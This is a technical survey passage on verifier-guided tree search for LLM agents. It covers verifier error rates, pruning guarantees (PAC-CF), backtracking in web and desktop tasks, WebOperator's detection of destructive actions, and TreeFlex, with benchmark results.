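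To control the verifier's accuracy, they built an artificial one that had access to the right answer. With probability $\tau$ it returned the true score $s$, and otherwise it returned $1 - s$. Re-ranking improved steadily as $\tau$ rose. Tree search did worse than re-ranking whenever $\tau$ was 0.8 or lower, but improved sharply at 0.9 and overtook it. A wrong score does more harm in tree search because it can come early. If a faulty first line scores well, the search keeps building on it and explores little else.

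Language models of the time fell short of that level. Given a correct and a wrong program, GPT-4-Turbo scored the correct one higher about 76% of the time on the two database benchmarks, but 94% of the time on maths. Verifiers did much better when shown what a program did when executed, which raised GPT-3.5-Turbo's accuracy from 67% to 90% on the database benchmark Spider. Even with a fine-tuned verifier that saw these execution results, tree search solved fewer Spider tasks than re-ranking (67.5% against 70.3%). With a perfect verifier, tree search would have solved more (76.2% against 71.0%).

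The 90% figure is not a general threshold. It comes from old models, an artificial verifier that made its errors at random, and short programs, which are so easy to finish that a few complete attempts cover most of the options. On VisualWebArena, Koh and colleagues found that tree search beat re-ranking even though the verifier was far from perfect. A web agent may take a wrong turn early in every complete attempt and get lost, which leaves re-ranking with nothing good to choose from.

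### Lenient verdicts in a wide search

Searching also changes the mix of results that the verifier has to judge. An agent working alone on VisualWebArena succeeded in 47% of the runs that Andrade and colleagues collected. A search tries many routes, most of which lead nowhere. Suppose that only 5% of the end states it reaches are correct, and that the verifier has the TPR of 90% and TNR of 47% measured for the ordinary verifier on that benchmark. The share of accepted end states that are correct is then

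$$\frac{0.05 \times 0.90}{0.05 \times 0.90 + 0.95 \times 0.53} = \frac{0.045}{0.5485} \approx 8\%$$

The same verifier had a precision of 60% on single runs. With the stricter verifier's TPR of 84% and TNR of 71%, 13% of the accepted end states would be correct. For half of them to be correct, a verifier with a TPR of 90% would need a TNR of about 95%. A search that stops at the first end state a lenient verifier accepts will usually stop at a wrong one.

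Most searches do better than this because they compare scores instead of stopping at the first result the verifier accepts. But they too are more likely to find a wrong end state with a top score as they get wider. If 1% of wrong end states receive a top score, a search that reaches 20 wrong end states has an 18% chance of finding at least one that does, and a search that reaches 200 has an 87% chance.

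Experiments in maths had similar results. *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) studies how a search chooses which partial solutions to keep, in one case from 256 candidates. A selection counts as a failure if some candidates could still have led to the right answer but the verifier kept none of them. The paper identifies these failures as the root cause of the search's poor scaling. On VisualWebArena, however, success was still rising at 20 pages per decision, the largest budget Koh and colleagues tried, so leniency had not yet cancelled the benefit of a bigger tree.

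*Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Moitra, Risteski and Foster, 2025) proposes a way to limit the damage from a verifier's errors when it guides a model's writing. Small errors grow because each choice builds on the previous ones. Suppose a verifier overrates the wrong continuation by 10% at each of 20 steps, and the model samples in proportion to the scores. The total distortion is then a factor of $1.1^{20} \approx 6.7$. The paper's algorithm, VGB, treats writing as a random walk on a tree of partial texts. At each point it may extend the text or step back, with probabilities that depend on the model and the verifier, so no early choice is final. The paper proves that this makes the result more robust to the verifier's errors. Stepping back is easy in a text, where the system only deletes the last words, but it can be slow or impossible on a website.

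### Good branches lost for good

A verifier can also be too strict in the middle of a search. To save computation, many searches prune, which means that they drop low-scoring branches and never return to them. *Can Transformers Learn to Verify During Backtracking Search?* (2026) calculates what this risks. If the verifier wrongly abandons a good branch with probability $\alpha$ at each check, and the path to the solution passes $m$ independent checks, the path survives with probability

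$$(1 - \alpha)^m$$

If a verifier wrongly rejects a good step 5% of the time, a good path survives ten checks about 60% of the time. With a 1% error rate, it survives about 90% of the time. The verifier can also make the opposite error and let the search continue down a dead branch. An exhaustive search then loses at most the time it takes to explore everything below that branch before backing out.

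A lenient verifier is much less risky when it judges unfinished work than when it judges finished work. When an agent is shopping online, a search that continues from a doubtful results page spends a few unnecessary clicks, but one that accepts the wrong phone case ends there. This assumes that the search can back out of a dead branch and recognise the solution when it finds it.

Averaging more scores doesn't stop a search from discarding the best action if the verifier makes the same mistake every time. *PAC-CF* (Qian, Chen and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated this with 24 route-planning puzzles, where the goal was to find the shortest round trip through 50 cities. A language model scored each possible next city 16 times, and an exact solver supplied the best route. Where the best next city was not the nearest one, the model ranked it about fifth on average. Keeping the top four candidates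 discarded it at 64% of these points, and keeping the top six discarded it at 39%. Keeping the top four never preserved the whole best route, and keeping the top six preserved it in one puzzle. The average rank was the same with one score as with 16, so averaging had reduced the noise without correcting the order.

Their analysis separates noise, which averaging removes, from a bias of up to $L$ per candidate, which remains. This bias can make the observed gap between two candidates up to $2L$ smaller than the true gap, and the observed gap must exceed $2L$ to show which candidate is better. Their guarantee of safe removal therefore requires a true gap of more than $4L$, which is more than 20 points if scores out of 100 can be off by 5.

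Since nobody knows $L$ in practice, PAC-CF measures a safe gap directly:

1. The developer runs the existing search on practice tasks, without the new pruning rule, and records every candidate's score.
2. Afterwards, an independent check identifies the candidates that led to a solution.
3. At each decision with at least one such candidate, the developer measures how far the best of them scored below the leader. The largest of these gaps becomes the task's value.
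4. The developer sorts the values of the $n$ tasks and takes number $\lceil 0.95(n+1) \rceil$ as the threshold. With 99 tasks, this is the 95th smallest.
5. In use, the search drops only candidates that score further below the leader than this threshold.

Qian and colleagues illustrate the rule with the game of 24, in which a player combines four numbers to make 24. Starting from 4, 7, 8 and 8, the verifier scores three possible next steps at 82, 80 and 76. Only the third leads to a solution. It divides 8 by 8, which leaves 4, 7 and 1, and 4 × (7 − 1) = 24. Keeping the top two steps would discard it, but PAC-CF keeps it if the threshold is at least 6.

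For a new task of the same kind, the threshold has at least a 95% chance of keeping at least one workable branch at every such decision that the original search would have reached. Once the threshold drops a branch, the search takes a different path and may reach decisions that the guarantee doesn't cover.

Across three kinds of task and five search methods, PAC-CF made modest savings of 6% to 9% in model requests and 7% to 10% in tokens. Average success rose by 1.1 points with the smallest budget and by 0.2 points with the largest, though the 0.2-point gain could be due to chance. On the game of 24, success fell by 1 to 2 points. ToolTree, which normally keeps a fixed number of branches, gained the most, at 4.4 points. Developers also have to repeat the calibration for every new verifier, search method or kind of task, which requires practice tasks with reliable answers.

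### Getting back to an earlier page

In a puzzle, the program can restore any earlier position exactly. Koh and colleagues did something similar by resetting their copy of a website and repeating the agent's clicks, but an agent can't reset a real shop's website. Even if the agent buys nothing, the stock, prices or order of results may have changed by the time the search returns to an earlier page.

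Desktop applications pose a similar problem. *BEAP-Agent* (Lu, Weng and colleagues, 2026) lets an agent backtrack by itself on OSWorld. A tracker built on GPT-4o monitors the run and triggers a return when the current route looks hopeless. The agent then clicks its way back to an earlier state, and the tracker checks whether it has arrived. Lu and colleagues found that the mistake usually lay several steps back, so undoing only the last action was rarely enough.

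The tracker triggered a return in 36% of the tasks, and the agent got back to a valid state 65.5% of the time. The agent succeeded on 28.2% of tasks with backtracking and 26.3% without, a difference of about seven tasks. Because about a third of returns fail, a search can't always go back to an earlier state.

Destructive actions are the harder problem. Koh and colleagues suggest a classifier that predicts them and keeps the search from trying them, or fixed rules that put certain pages off limits. Either would be enough for a task that only looks something up, but an agent told to buy a phone case must eventually place an order, so the search has to allow that action without taking it just to explore.

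### WebOperator

*WebOperator* (Dihan, Hashem and colleagues, 2025) uses a best-first search designed around this problem. GPT-4o proposes the actions and scores them before the system executes anything.

At each page, the system asks for up to three actions, each time with a different context, such as a shorter history or examples from earlier runs. It rejects actions that can't work, such as clicking a disabled button, and asks for a replacement. The model has also written a checklist of $L$ subgoals for the task. The score of an action $a$ is the average over the checklist of how likely the model thinks each item is to be done or under way:

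$$r(a) = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\left[P_l(\text{yes}) + \tfrac{1}{2}P_l(\text{in progress})\right]$$

Suppose the checklist for the phone case task has four items: find the cases, compare prices, confirm that the case is opaque, and order it. If the model assigns probability 1 to the first item being done, the second in progress and the other two not started after the list is sorted, then the sorting action gets a score of (1 + 0.5)/4 = 0.375.

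When two proposals amount to the same action, the system adds their scores, so two identical proposals scored 0.4 each beat a single proposal scored 0.5. Rewarding agreement this way often helps. But if an agent habitually proposes clicking the first product, the repeated proposals would inflate that action's score.

The system checks for destructive actions twice. Before execution, it flags any press of Enter and any click on a button, unless the button has a harmless label such as "back" or "search". It does not flag clicks on links. After execution, it checks what the browser sent to the server. A GET request normally only fetches data, while POST, PUT, PATCH and DELETE requests usually change something. The second check confirmed only about 37% of the first check's warnings. Most of the false alarms do little harm, because the search only postpones a harmless click. Missing a destructive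 action is more serious, because the second check happens after the action has taken effect. Both checks would miss a link that changes data through a GET request.

Because of these warnings, the search favors safe actions early on and postpones destructive ones until there is good reason to take them. It also delays the action that ends the task until the score is high. In the phone case, the search would sort the list and read several product pages before pressing the order button.

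Once the second check confirms a destructive action, the search discards every earlier state and makes the current page the new root of its tree. The old pages may no longer match the shop's records, so returning to them could mislead the agent. The reset keeps the search consistent but doesn't cancel an order the agent has already placed.

Otherwise the system can go back, after testing the route. It finds the nearest checkpoint, a page with its own address that stays the same after a refresh. It opens this page in a second browser tab and repeats only the remaining steps, such as scrolling or filling in a form. Before each step, it compares the part of the page around the relevant element with a stored copy. If they differ, it abandons the route and leaves the main tab where it was. If everything matches, the agent continues from the restored page. Both tabs use the same server, so repeating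 a route that included placing an order could place the order again. The reset prevents this for every destructive action the system has detected, because no route in the new tree includes one.

Dihan and colleagues concede that on a site that changes constantly, every return may fail. The search then becomes an ordinary single run.

### What the search contributed

WebOperator completed 54.6% of the 812 WebArena tasks with GPT-4o, compared with 19.2% for the search of Koh and colleagues. About 40% of the successful runs backtracked at least once. These scores are weak evidence about the effect of search alone. ScribeAgent reached 53.0% without tree search, and Dihan and colleagues took the other systems' scores from the original papers instead of rerunning the systems. Some of WebOperator's prompts also include examples from earlier runs on WebArena's own sites.

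Their ablations are more informative. They added one part at a time and tested each version on a subset of 155 tasks:

| Version | Success rate | Tasks solved | Actions generated per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic agent, one action at a time | 47.7% | 74 | 9.3 |
| + offers only feasible kinds of action | 49.0% | 76 | 9.2 |
| + rejects invalid actions | 53.5% | 83 | 8.7 |
| + several proposals | 52.9% | 82 | 24.1 |
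| + merges duplicates | 54.2% | 84 | 25.4 |
| + varies the context | 54.8% | 85 | 25.3 |
| + plain tree search | 51.6% | 80 | 24.8 |
| + handles destructive actions, uses checkpoints | 51.6% | 80 | 27.1 |
| + selection rules | 58.7% | 91 | 29.7 |
| + tests the return route in a second tab | 60.0% | 93 | 31.3 |

The basic agent already solved nearly half of these tasks, so most of the complete system's lead over the 2024 search does not come from its own search. Rejecting invalid actions let the agent solve seven more tasks with slightly fewer actions. With plain tree search, the agent solved five fewer. The rules for choosing the next action then added eleven, the largest gain from any part of the search. The complete system solved eight more tasks than the best version without tree search.

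Handling destructive actions and adding checkpoints left the overall success rate unchanged, though it rose on the forum site and fell on the map site. Success rate is a poor measure of how well destructive actions are handled, because an unwanted order lowers it only if the benchmark's script detects the order. Differences of two or five tasks out of 155 could also be due to chance.

### Comparing the costs

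The best comparisons of cost use the same agent with and without the extra method:

| Method | Extra work | Success without | Success with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-first search, Koh and colleagues | Up to 20 times the model calls | 24.5% | 37.0% |
| WebOperator, all parts | 3.4 times the generated actions | 47.7% | 60.0% |
| Written feedback, Andrade and colleagues | 2.2 times the tokens | 45% | 54% |

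The multiples can't be ranked exactly because their units differ. In Koh and colleagues' work, a model call that proposes an action cost about twice as much as one that judges a page, while WebOperator's count of actions leaves out the calls that score them. Part of WebOperator's gain also comes from improvements unrelated to search.

Andrade and colleagues report that their agent with feedback beat the previous best agent on VisualWebArena by 20 points with a lower token overhead. Much of that lead may come from the model, since Gemini 2.5 Flash with no verifier did far better than the older GPT-4o with search. Nobody has yet run both methods with the same model and number of tokens, so the table doesn't show which makes better use of computation.

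Search also keeps the user waiting. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, tree search took between four and seven minutes per query on the harder database benchmark, while re-ranking took 16 to 24 seconds. Tree search on websites also spends time loading and restoring pages, which faster models don't reduce.

### Letting the model choose the branch

In all of these searches, a fixed rule picks the next branch from the verifier's scores. A page's score does not change when the agent finds new evidence on another branch, and the agent can't tell from it what to do on that page. *TreeFlex* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) lets the agent's own model choose the next branch.

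The model alternates between two roles, Reflection and Execution. In Reflection, it sees the task and a short summary of every saved state, picks one state and writes an instruction for what to do there. The system restores that state, and the model switches to Execution, where it sees only the path that led there. It works until it saves a new state or proposes a solution. The model then returns to Reflection, where it approves the solution or sends the work back to any saved state. In the phone case example, the model might read that the first case is transparent, return to the results page and write "sort by price and check each description". The context of the new attempt would not include the failed one.

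Li and colleagues also trained the model to navigate, using GRPO. They counted each complete search as one attempt and gave a reward of 1 for a right answer or a repaired program, with no reward for branching itself. In successful searches, a turn with an invalid tool call received no reward, and on research questions, a turn spent on work outside the instruction received a fifth less.

The tests covered 150 research questions on a fixed collection of documents and the 500 software faults of SWE-bench Verified. FoldAgent, the main rival, hands subtasks to temporary branches and keeps only their reports. The research agents had 4 billion parameters and the coding agents 9 billion:

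| | Research, untrained | Research, trained | Coding, untrained | Coding, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent with one history | 36.2% | 41.5% | – | – |
| FoldAgent | 33.1% | 42.8% | 31.7% | 43.3% |
| FoldAgent, step-by-step prompt | – | – | 49.5% | 45.2% |
| TreeFlex | 43.6% | 48.8% | 51.1% | 54.9% |

TreeFlex beats the best FoldAgent result on coding by 5.4 points. Its 11.6-point lead over the trained FoldAgent overstates its advantage. The untrained FoldAgent came within two points of the untrained TreeFlex when its prompt told it to divide the work into small steps. Training then made that version of FoldAgent worse, partly because it rewarded only runs that ended with a formal finish, which the test did not require.

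On research questions, TreeFlex generated almost seven times as many tokens as the ordinary agent and made 30 retrieval calls instead of 5. The extra calls alone don't explain the gain, because five runs of the ordinary agent with a majority vote used 27 calls and reached only 44.0% accuracy. Accuracy rose most on hard questions, from 3.9% to 13.4%, compared with 90.5% to 92.7% on easy ones. On coding, a run took 29 minutes with TreeFlex and 6 with the trained FoldAgent.

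It is less clear that going back to earlier states produced the gains. On coding, the share of runs that returned to an earlier state fell from 43% to 12% during training, while success rose. On research questions, three versions with different training settings branched in 59%, 66% and 83% of their runs late in training, but their accuracy differed by only about two points. Shorter contexts and the review before finishing may matter as much as the tree. Each version was trained only once, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

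When Reflection approves a solution, it acts as a model-based verifier, but it reads summaries instead of the raw evidence. If Execution writes that it compared all the prices, Reflection has no screenshot to check that against. The problem that WebOperator addresses also didn't arise in the tests, because the documents never changed and the system could restore a saved copy of the code. In a real shop, returning to an earlier state would restore the agent's notes about the results page but would not cancel any order it had placed since.
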